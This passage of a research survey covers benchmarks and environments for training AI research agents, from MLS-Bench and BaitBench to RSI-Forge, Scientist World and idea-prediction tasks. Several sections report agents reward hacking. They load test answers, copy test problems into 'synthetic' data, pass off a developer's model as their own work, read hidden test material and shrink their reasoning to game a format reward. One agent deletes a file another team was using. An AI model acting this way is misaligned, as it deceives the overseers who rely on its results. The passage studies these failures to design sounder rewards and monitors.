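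Cost limits how many such tasks a training run could use. Running all of MLS-Bench takes about 705 H100-hours, or five per task. A group of eight rollouts on one task would take around 40 H100-hours, or $100 to $120 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume. Falck and colleagues say that people have to build each of these benchmarks by hand, which is why other groups build environments automatically.

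### When a higher score means little

An agent that tests many versions of its method on the same data will gradually overfit to it. If the labels in a test set are coin flips, no method can be expected to beat 50%. Yet if an agent tries 100 random rules on 20 such labels, the best rule will score about 77%. With 20,000 labels, the best of 100 would score only about 51%. A larger test set greatly reduces this inflation, though it grows again as the agent makes more attempts.

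Lyu and colleagues saw this happen when they applied more optimization to MLS-Bench. They gave two systems the scores from only two of a task's three settings. One system searched through generations of programs, and the other updated the weights of a Qwen model using the results of its experiments. Scores in the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden setting fell. The weight-updating experiment covered only two tasks, but it closely resembles reinforcement learning on such tasks.

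Ordinary agents with three attempts per task didn't have this problem. For most models, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings narrowed from the first attempt to the last. A score that works well for an agent with three attempts may therefore stop working after thousands.

An agent can also mistake random variation for progress. Training runs that differ only in their random seeds end with slightly different losses. If these losses have a standard deviation of 0.01 and an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect, the lowest loss will be about 0.019 below average, which the agent can easily report as an improvement. Repeating the best run with new seeds would expose the mistake, but it uses compute that the agent could spend on another idea.

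Benchmark rankings have the same weakness. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 1.8 points after three runs each, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven agents on 18 research tasks, and the margins between the leaders are also small relative to the variation between seeds.

Noise in the score does more harm when the score is used for training than when it is used for ranking, because two runs almost never reach exactly the same loss and GRPO amplifies small differences within a group. A designer can average the score over several seeds or round it to remove differences smaller than the noise, though rounding also hides small real gains.

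### Cheating and the defenses against it

Fitting the test data can be an honest mistake, but other agents have broken explicit rules. Rank and colleagues used a language-model judge to inspect the agents' code and data on PostTrainBench, and in one set of agents it raised 23 flags for training on test material. Twelve of those flags came from 84 runs of Opus 4.6, which had the highest score. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others wrote test questions into their own "synthetic" data, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems. After several failed attempts at training, another agent submitted the developer's official model as its own work.

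If the judge flags a PostTrainBench run for cheating, the run gets the score of the untrained base model. This removes any gain from detected cheating, but it only weakly deters an agent whose training has failed, because that agent would get about the base score anyway. In reinforcement learning, it would be safer to score flagged runs below honest failures, provided that the judge rarely flags honest work.

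*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut they could ignore. It uses three prediction tasks built from artificial data. In the first, the same sources, such as customers, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a customer's past values instead of learning a general rule. In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are random. The agent sees its public score, and a hidden dataset without the shortcut shows whether a gain is real.

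Across seven agents, two language-model judges labeled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated customers and 16.3% on the task with random labels, where many agents experimented before making an honest submission. In most of the runs that both judges labeled as hacking, the agent showed that it recognized the problem, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning its own method.

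Arguably, not all of this counts as hacking. Half of the runs used a prompt with an instruction to get a high public score and no mention of validity. Looking up a known customer is also good practice if a company only wants predictions for its existing customers. The other half of the runs are stronger evidence of hacking, because their prompt included an explicit warning against such shortcuts and the judges still labeled 54.0% of those runs as hacking.

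Prasad and colleagues first tried that warning as a defense. It lowered the rate by about six percentage points, but most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. The researchers also asked agents to note, when logging each experiment, whether it was valid. The rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it, so the agents could evidently identify a bad method and submit it anyway.

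Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

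These scenarios are ordinary computer tasks rather than research, so the rates can't be compared with BaitBench's. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The test is also fairly small. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The small sample can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, though, and the two Google models suggest that a single developer's models can differ widely. The rates describe finished models, and a model trained further on a flawed reward may cheat much more.

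Agents may copy a cheat even after it has been caught. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without seeing an example. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and still 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Research systems that show agents a record of earlier attempts should therefore probably delete rejected cheats instead of just labeling them.

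Monitoring the whole attempt can detect cheats that a final score misses. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute had a language model read the reasoning and actions of agents in its own evaluations. The institute tested this monitor on cheats that people had already found, and it treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some cheats.

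A more direct remedy for the shortcuts in BaitBench is to compute the reward on the hidden dataset, where looking up old customers doesn't help. This works there because Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts and knew how to remove them. With real data, a designer has to guess which regularities an agent might exploit, and any that remain in both datasets will raise both scores. A reward computed on hidden data also leaks a little information about that data to the model at every update, so researchers need another dataset, never used for the reward, to test whether the model has improved.

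## Generating tested research tasks from papers and datasets

PaperBenchX took about ten expert hours per task, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a training set of thousands of tasks. Task creation can be automated on a much larger scale in programming, where verifiers already exist. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable tasks, which its developers made by mining bug fixes from GitHub and planting new bugs.

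Research papers and datasets rarely come with a verifier, so whoever builds the task has to write one. Kaggle contests at least come with a metric chosen by their organizers. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 machine-learning tasks from several sources and warns that objectives generated automatically for plain datasets vary more in quality. The *MLExpert* project had agents convert contests into tasks, but people still removed those with faulty labels or scoring.

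Two projects from 2026 do without both the contests and the human check. ML-AutoResearch starts from datasets, and RSI-Forge starts from papers.

### From a topic to a working task

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) used GPT-5 for every step of task building. GPT-5 first lists research topics in batches, with the earlier topics in its prompt so that it doesn't repeat them. For each topic it proposes a task, a metric and a dataset. The software looks for the dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public data, and drops the topic if nothing matches closely enough. GPT-5 then reads a few rows of the data and writes the instructions, a simple baseline and an evaluator, which is the program that scores submissions.

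For the topic "optimizers for small language models", the result might be a public text dataset, a short training script that uses AdamW, and an evaluator that reports the loss.

GPT-5 tests each task by attempting it. The task passes if the attempt causes no error and the evaluator returns a finite number. Otherwise, the software randomly chooses whether GPT-5 repairs the code using the error log or rewrites it from scratch. Cai and colleagues found that mixing the two works best, because always repairing the code preserves a flawed design and always restarting throws away useful work.

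Of 1,000 topics, 914 had valid data (or needed none), and 555 of those became working tasks. GPT-5 couldn't get the other 359 to run.

This test shows that a task runs, but not that its score measures what the instructions describe. In one published example, the agent must answer questions from ten paragraphs and pick the sentences that support each answer. The baseline trains no model. It answers "yes" to questions that begin with words such as "is" or "did", answers the rest with a paragraph's title, and scores 0.022 out of 1. The evaluator grades submissions on a public validation set, and the baseline script loads the same set with the answers, so an agent could get a perfect score by copying them.

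Cai and colleagues then had GPT-5 attempt each working task up to 256 times:

| GPT-5's results | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the baseline consistently | 175 | 31.5% |
| Beats it in some attempts | 185 | 33.3% |
| Gives valid results but never beats it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never gives a valid result | 72 | 13.0% |

They conclude that the tasks extend to the limit of GPT-5's ability. That is probably true of many, but a task with a broken evaluator or impossible instructions would also end up among the last 72. Someone would have to read a sample to find out how many are hard rather than broken.

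### Training on a stronger model's attempts

Cai and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-5's attempts, including its reasoning and commands. They collected about 34,000 attempts and kept 17,000. Of the filters they compared, keeping only attempts that beat the baseline worked best. This filter uses the score to select which attempts the smaller models imitate, but the models get no reward for their own attempts, as they would in reinforcement learning.

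They tested the students on MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks, and on MLAgentBench, which has different tasks and code. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three evaluation seeds.

| Model size | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.101 ± 0.100 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 0.044 ± 0.077 | 0.215 ± 0.212 |
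| 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 0.126 ± 0.127 | 0.420 ± 0.193 |

All six averages rose, by 5.7 to 9.1% on MLGym, but the size of the gains is uncertain. On MLAgentBench, the trained 8-billion-weight model scored 0.425, 0.219 and 0.000 with the three seeds. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training itself with new seeds, the MLGym gains were 4.4% for the 8-billion model and 4.0% for the 14-billion one. On AutoResearch, where an agent tunes the training of a small language model, the trained models lowered the prediction error by 5% on their first attempt, but Cai and colleagues don't report how much that result varied.

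Much of the gain came from finishing the task at all. On three reinforcement-learning tasks in MLGym, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model never produced a valid result, while the trained one did so in every run. Untrained models often repeated the same useless edits to their code until they ran out of turns.

Some of the other gains look suspicious. On CIFAR-10, an image classification benchmark, the trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models both averaged an accuracy of 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.577. Three runs can only produce those figures if two score exactly 100% and the third scores zero, but even excellent classifiers get some CIFAR-10 images wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model's image captioning result, 0.760 ± 0.416, also requires two perfect scores, and a perfect score requires captions that match the reference captions almost word for word. The agents may have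 found the test answers, or the scoring may have failed. If any of GPT-5's attempts copied answers in the way the example task allows, they would have easily beaten the baseline and passed the filter, so the students could have learned to do the same.

Cai and colleagues also used the open-weight Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5 as the model to imitate, though GPT-5 had built the tasks. They report gains of about 3%, but the evidence is weak for the 8-billion-parameter model, which improved with one seed, got worse with another and stayed level with the third.

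They call reinforcement learning on these tasks a natural next step, but it would be slow because every rollout has to train and test models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, shortened the runs by generating tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each. This cut running time more than 13-fold and made reinforcement learning practical. On a smaller version of the Kaggle benchmark MLE-bench, their three Qwen3 models won 20 to 67% more medals than versions trained by imitation. However, the tiny datasets limit what an agent can learn, since the benefits of many methods appear only on large ones.

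### Three agents for each paper

Unlike a dataset, a paper provides a research question, a method and a measured result. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, October 2026), written by a team mostly at Scale AI, describes a system that turns papers into environments. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and uses the improved abilities to make further improvements.

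Three agents build each environment, and a fourth, the solver, later attempts the task:

| Agent | Job | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the instructions, starting solution, data and evaluator, and sets a target score | None |
| Reproducer | Implements the paper's method, using the paper and the solver's materials | The author's own implementation, the construction history, the test data and the target |
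| Reviewer | Checks that the instructions are clear and the evaluator measures the stated goal | The author's working context |
| Solver | Tries to improve the starting solution | The paper, the reproduced method and the test data |

The reproducer's score on the held-out test set becomes the reproduced baseline. This score has to beat the starting solution's score, or the environment fails. This is a much better test than checking that the code runs, because it shows that somebody who knows only the paper and the instructions can make progress. It also exposes instructions that leave out something only the author knew.

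In the main run, however, Claude Opus 5 played all three roles. Separate contexts stop the agents from copying one another, but not from making the same mistake independently. Wang and colleagues didn't test the system with any of the roles removed.

They screened 10,800 papers from 2026, judged 2,117 suitable and started on 213. Of those, 199 passed the design stage, 198 the build, 189 the independent reproduction and 180 the final test. The team stopped there, so the 85% success rate applies only to the 213 papers they tried. They made another 30 tasks with GPT-5.6-sol as the builder, for a total of 210. Only 6 of the first 180 tasks are about machine learning. The rest come from 17 other fields, such as robotics, neuroscience and finance.

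Few environments were right the first time. Of the 180, 79% needed at least one repair, and the author agent had up to three attempts per stage. A language model sorted the repairs by the faults they dealt with, and a repair could involve several:

| Fault | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| A check couldn't detect the failure it was meant to detect | 66% |
| Instructions were wrong or incomplete | 63% |
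| A check inspected a different copy of the code | 54% |
| The score could rise without the intended work | 37% |

Three of these four faults concern the verifier, not the research problem, and code with any of them can run without an error. ML-AutoResearch's test would miss such faults, and its example task has the last one.

### Putting different scores on one scale

The raw scores in RSI-Forge are in different units, such as metres walked by a robot or errors in a weather estimate. To compare them, Wang and colleagues convert each score v to

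b(v) = (v − w) / (u − w)

Here w is the starting solution's score and u is the target. The starting solution gets 0 and the target gets 1.

In the weather environment, the solver estimates the state of a simulated system from a few simulated forecasts and noisy observations of half of its variables. It can practise on 160 cases. The evaluator then tests it on 324 others, simulated under different conditions. The starting solution has an average error of 1.786, the reproduced method has 1.390, and the target is 1.156, so the reproduced baseline scores

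b(1.390) = (1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = (−0.396) / (−0.630) ≈ 0.63

The formula works even though lower errors are better, because both differences are negative. A solver that cut the error to 1.300 would score 0.77, and one that raised it to 1.900 would score −0.18.

The target is often a theoretical limit or the result of an idealized solution that uses information the solver doesn't have. The target may be unreachable, so a score of 0.8 could be nearly the best possible in one environment and mediocre in another.

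For training with GRPO, the conversion would make almost no difference, because shifting or rescaling every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The position of zero still matters for submissions that break the rules, because a judge reads each submission and gives those a zero. A cheat that gets caught therefore scores higher than an honest attempt that makes the starting solution worse. PostTrainBench's penalty has a similar weakness.

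### What experts thought of the environments

Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields rated 90 of the environments from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, with one expert per environment. Three language-model judges rated the same 90. These are the qualities on which the experts gave the highest and lowest marks:

| Quality | Experts | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve on the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
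| Score separates better attempts from worse ones | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithfulness to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Resistance to exhaustion by one idea | 3.09 | 3.98 |

The environments can measure progress, but a single good idea may account for most of the progress they can measure. In one environment, an expert found that a search method supplied with the task covered about 69% of the intended range in five minutes of compute. This matters for training because once a model has learned that idea, nearly all its rollouts will earn about the same reward.

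The lower marks for faithfulness mostly reflect the simplifications that made the tasks practical to run. One paper used recordings of brain activity to identify which of 50 kinds of object a person was looking at. The environment replaced the recordings and the paper's neural network with small artificial arrays and a simple linear model of the brain. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness, while the judges gave it 4.5 on average.

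The judges were more generous than the experts partly because only the experts could see how solvers had done. But one of the three judges, Claude Opus 5, had also built these environments. Developers who used such judges to approve new tasks without expert review would probably let through tasks that are easy to exhaust.

### Beating the reproduced baseline

Wang and colleagues gave four models three sessions of up to an hour in each of 120 environments. Later sessions started from the code and notes of earlier ones. The median final scores were 0.80 for Claude Opus 5, 0.76 for GPT-5.6-sol, 0.65 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 68 of the 120 environments, at least one model beat the reproduced baseline in at least one session.

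The models beat an agent's reimplementation of each paper's method, on a reduced version of the problem and under a tight compute limit, so these wins don't mean they advanced 68 research problems. Claude Opus 5 may have implemented or tuned some methods worse than the researchers who invented them, and the reproducer typically accounted for only about 3% of the tokens used to build an environment. The models also tended to win where the baseline was weaker, with a median baseline of 0.46 in the 68 environments where a model won and 0.76 in the other 52. They had 12 chances in each environment, because four models each ran three sessions.

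A language model that read the records found that the solvers did more than tuning in 95% of their winning sessions. This broad category includes changes to the method, but also repairs to code that didn't run.

Weaker models were also more easily misled by noise. In the sessions with usable records, 73% of the improvements that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the reported standard error of the score, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 5. In 22 of the 480 series of sessions, a model accessed hidden test material or another run's graded results, which some environments had left accessible. Excluding those series hardly changed the scores. In reinforcement learning, however, even a rare leak would be dangerous, because the algorithm would reinforce any attempt that benefited from it.

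Nobody has yet reported training a model on these environments. The study used models with fixed weights, so it can't show whether training on such tasks improves research ability.

### Keeping the paper's method out of the task

If a task built from a paper gives away the paper's solution, a solver can copy it instead of finding its own. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) deals with this problem in Scientist World, a set of 1,000 environments that agents built from AI papers. The team released the set in November 2026.

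The builder agents reproduce the paper's method in a separate folder. They must write the problem statement without naming or describing that method. The evaluator reads only a method's outputs, such as a file of predictions, and never runs its code. As a test of this separation, deleting the method's folder must not change the evaluation. In the same environment, a solver can then either receive the folder and try to improve the method, or start with an empty folder and have to invent one.

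One environment comes from *Transformers without Normalization*, which replaces a standard component of neural networks with a simpler function. The problem statement asks whether such networks can train well with that component removed or replaced. During the final check, an agent found that the evaluator still loaded the reproduced network, which gave away the method, so the agent rewrote the evaluator. But the question still contains part of the discovery. Most researchers had assumed that these networks needed the component, and a solver learns from the question that it is worth trying to do without it. Recently trained models may also remember the paper.

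Lu and colleagues tested models in ten of the environments that need less compute. The models beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started from it and in 74% when they started from nothing. Lu and colleagues describe this as surpassing the human researchers, but the objection to RSI-Forge's 68 wins applies here too, because the models were compared with an agent's scaled-down reproduction. Half of the 1,000 took less than about half an hour of GPU time to build.

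Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also trained a model. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from earlier attempts, then used GRPO on 1,500 ideas that agents had already carried out, so the measured results could serve as rewards without new experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol then implemented one idea from each version of the model for each of ten held-out papers. On a scale where 0 equals the paper's method and 100 is a typical result for leading models, the median rose from 41 before training to 84 after imitation and 106 after GRPO. The means were 51, 63 and 90. The result is promising because the rewards came from experiments instead of a judge's opinion of a plan, but with one idea per paper, a few lucky ideas could account for much of the difference.

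### What the filters leave out

All three systems need a score that a program can compute, which rules out a lot of research before anyone builds a task. RSI-Forge accepts a paper only if it has a numerical objective with a clear direction, a measured baseline, a metric that a fixed script can compute, a method that fits the compute budget, room for improvement and a suitable license. A paper about an open trade-off, such as accuracy against cost, fails unless the builders can turn one side into a fixed limit.

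Lu and colleagues started with 124,816 papers. They kept only papers whose main contribution is a method with measurable results, and dropped those that mainly contribute theory, a benchmark, a survey or a finding. They favored papers that agents could reproduce with few resources.

In the optimizer example, these filters would probably keep the paper that introduced a new optimizer but might discard the study by Wen and colleagues. The study could be discarded because its main contribution is showing that badly tuned baselines had inflated earlier claims.

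Even a paper that passes can produce a task that leaves out the paper's most important question. Lu and colleagues forbid scores based on running time, because the same code runs at different speeds on different machines, so builders have to use a substitute such as the number of training steps. The substitute makes scores repeatable, but a task that compared Muon with AdamW only by training steps would omit the comparison at equal running time, which AdamW won in the language-model runs by Akhtar and colleagues.

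The later checks also affect which papers become tasks. Lu and colleagues require the reproduction to support the paper's central claim, and RSI-Forge requires the reproduced method to beat the starting solution. Both rules remove broken environments, but also papers whose claims are false. A model trained on the remaining tasks would practise improving methods that work and would rarely have to discover that a published method fails.

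*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) built tasks from published findings, starting with 5,878 candidate papers from nine scientific fields. In each open-ended task, the agent receives the earlier research and an anomaly that the research left unexplained, but not the published conclusion. A short script can't decide whether the agent's explanation is as good as the published one, so tasks like these again need a judge.

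## Predicting which of two research ideas will work better

Research papers can supply the answers for a prediction task, because their result tables record which of several methods did best.

In the simplest version of this task, a model receives a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, and predicts which one won on most benchmarks. For the optimizer project, the goal might be to reach the lowest loss on five text datasets, and the ideas might be Muon and AdamW. If Muon had the lower loss on four of the five, the answer "Muon" earns a reward of 1 and "AdamW" earns 0.

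When a language model judges research ideas one at a time, the number it approves can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 1,099 research proposals was methodologically sound. The proposals came from conference submissions with the results removed, and the labels came from reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, those rates fell to 19.9% and 36.2%. Comparing two ideas avoids this problem because the model has to pick one.

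### From result tables to labeled pairs

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. (Jiaxin Wen, the lead author, is a different person from the Wen of the optimizer study.) The team collected papers from leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract each paper's goal, the methods it compared and their scores.

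Claude also described each method, leaving out the results. Authors often describe their baselines briefly and sometimes unfavorably, so the software looked up each baseline's original paper and Claude summarized that instead. If the software couldn't find the original, it dropped the baseline.

Each pair of ideas comes from a comparison within one paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. The idea that won on more benchmarks is labeled as better. Wen and colleagues removed ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. The majority vote makes the label less sensitive to one noisy benchmark, but it ignores the size of each win, so an idea that wins narrowly on three benchmarks and loses badly on two is still labeled as better.

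To keep the model from answering test questions from memory, the team split the pairs by date. They trained GPT-4.1, which had a knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024. The 6,000 training pairs come from before that date, and every test pair includes at least one idea published after it.

Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. They earned $5 per pair, but if another student found a mistake in their work, they lost $3 to that student. The most common error was getting the direction of a metric wrong. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacking models and bad in a paper about defending them. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The finished test set has 1,585 pairs.

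### What counts as chance

Language models often favor an option because of its position in the prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about each pair twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. This makes the usual 50% a misleading picture of chance:

| How the model answers | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% |
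| Guesses at random each time | 25% |
| Picks by something irrelevant that doesn't depend on order, such as the alphabet | 50% |
| Is right 75% of the time in each order, with independent errors | 56% |

The score is the share of pairs on which the model gave the same answer with the two ideas in both orders, multiplied by its accuracy on those pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That would be true only if the order almost never changed its answer. If the order changed its answer on 30% of the pairs, it was right on 74% of the rest. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

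### Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 against panels of experts

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 labels raised its score to 77%. The system also searches for related papers from before June 2024, summarizes them and discards the irrelevant ones. On 600 test pairs, this search raised the untrained model's score from 42.0% to 53.0% when the system summarized whole papers, but lowered it to 38.8% when the system used only abstracts. In Kanke's study, agents that read and searched before forecasting the results of their own small experiments did no better than the same model given only the starting paper and the experiment plans.

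Training on written reasoning didn't help either. GPT-4.1 wrote several arguments for each training pair, and the team kept only those that ended in the correct answer. A model trained on these arguments scored 48.0%, slightly below the untrained one. Wen and colleagues suspect that many of the arguments were unsound. With only two possible answers, an unsound argument still reaches the correct one about half the time, so checking only the answer leaves many unsound arguments in the training data.

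The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same labels. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset has no trivial shortcut, because a weaker model could have learned one too.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 of the test pairs. Each expert spent about nine minutes per pair, and each panel of five answered by majority vote. The panels were right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Picking the most accurate expert for each topic after the fact gives 60.0%.

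The experts shared little intuition about which idea would work better. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of the five-person panel 75.1% of the time. If all five had guessed at random, the average would still have been 69%, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the expert panels. The system may well be better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. However, the experts saw each pair in only one order, so they didn't have to meet the stricter rule for consistent answers.

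The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' execution study. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, which left 33 pairs after they excluded ties. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%, with a confidence interval of about 47% to 78%). Always choosing the baseline would have scored the same if 21 of the new ideas had lost.

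All of these models are now old. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more recent comparison with people. Models and 24 experts designed experiments for eight research problems, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is a different skill, because the models and experts could learn from each result before designing the next experiment. In the pairwise task, the model has to choose without any results.

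### A small model trained on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. The pairs come from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks until it shut down. Each label is based on results from one benchmark instead of a majority over several, so a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another.

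They kept only pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores. This excludes near-ties, which are the hardest to predict. No idea appears in both the training and the test set, but the two sets cover similar years, so the main test doesn't measure how well the model predicts later research.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in two ways. In supervised training, it learned to output the correct label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It gained 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, with up to 1 point added or subtracted for formatting. For the reinforcement learning, they used two variants of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

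The scores below all follow the same rule as before, so a pair counts only if the model is right in both orders:

| Model | Main test | Other fields, 2024 onward | Test pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no reasoning | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Supervised training | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| DAPO alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
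| GPT-5, high reasoning, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | Not tested |

Supervised training worked best on the main test, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on unfamiliar pairs. The middle column covers 705 pairs from subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Every model did much worse on these pairs, partly because they include near-ties. The trained models scored about the same as GPT-5 on them, but had led it by at least 10 points on the main test. Much of what the trained models had learned was evidently specific to the kinds of benchmark in their training data.

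For the last column, Mule and colleagues compare their best score of 67.5% with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version, which scored 77%, is a fairer comparison, but the copy of the test set they received had a different number of pairs.

Reinforcement learning also led to reward hacking. With DAPO alone, the model's answers first grew very long and then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to earn the format and answer rewards. When the team added a penalty for answers shorter than 600 characters, the model began to repeat the same three or four sentences before answering. The reward depended only on the final choice and the format, so it did not encourage useful reasoning.

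To prevent this, Mule and colleagues first trained the model on a small set of researchers' explanations, taken from their papers, of why one method had beaten another. Training with DAPO then produced coherent reasoning and a score of 71.4%. Training with Dr. GRPO led to the same score, but the model's reasoning shrank over time to superficial claims, for example that one idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

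### How well would "the newer idea wins" do?

A model may be able to guess an idea's age from its content, since a method built on an LSTM is probably older than one built on a large language model. In the main test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea worked better in 482 pairs and the older idea in 185, while the other 202 pairs contained ideas from the same year. Always picking the newer idea is therefore right for 72% of the pairs with different years. Combined with random guesses on the same-year pairs, this rule should score about 67% overall, higher than GPT-5's 61.1%.

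| Method | Newer idea won | Older idea won | Same year | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The newer idea wins" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67.1% |
| Supervised training | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 77.1% |
| DAPO alone | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% | 71.4% |

The trained models have learned more than this rule, because they are right on about 70% of the pairs where it always fails. But the supervised model is 15 points better when the newer idea won, so it probably relies on age to some extent. Its headline score of 77.1% is also less impressive compared with 67.1% than with 25% or 50%. It scores 65.4% on same-year pairs, which may be a better measure of its skill because the year is no help there.

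When Mule and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the winning ideas, the supervised model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.4%, so it wasn't relying on the original phrasing. Description length had little effect on its score, but the model trained with DAPO alone scored 78.7% when the winning idea had the longer description and 66.3% when the losing idea did.

The age of an idea could be an even stronger clue in the test set by Wen and colleagues, because every test pair must include an idea from after the June 2024 cutoff. If a paper compares a new method with baselines that all appeared before the cutoff, only pairs that include the new method can enter the test set. If the new method usually wins, a model can usually be right by picking the newer idea. A model that did only this would be wrong on every pair won by the older idea. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that their system's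 accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won.

They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which had little effect. Then they had a language model propose hundreds of other features that might indicate the winner, such as more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. For each feature, they compared the system's scores on pairs in which the winner had more of it and pairs in which the winner had less. The system averaged 81.3% when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. For 34 features, including greater complexity and a narrower focus on one task, the second score fell below 62%.

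No single feature explains the system's accuracy, but the tests cover only one feature at a time, and the system could be combining many weak clues. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that it relies on irrelevant features.

### What published results leave out

Stress tests can show whether a model has found a shortcut to the labels, but not whether the labels are right. The labels come from papers whose authors wanted their own method to win. *Weak baselines and reporting biases*, by McGreivy and Hakim, is one of the few attempts to measure the problem in machine learning. It reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). It found that 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. *Differentiable Programming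 for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) reports that of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

These figures come from one field, and other fields may be better or worse. But the optimizer study found the same fault in work on language models, where a badly tuned AdamW had inflated the claimed speedups. If poor tuning decided which idea in a pair won, neither of Wen and colleagues' safeguards would catch the error. The majority vote wouldn't help if the paper used the same poorly tuned baseline on every benchmark. The students would miss the error too, because they checked the label against the paper, and the two would agree.

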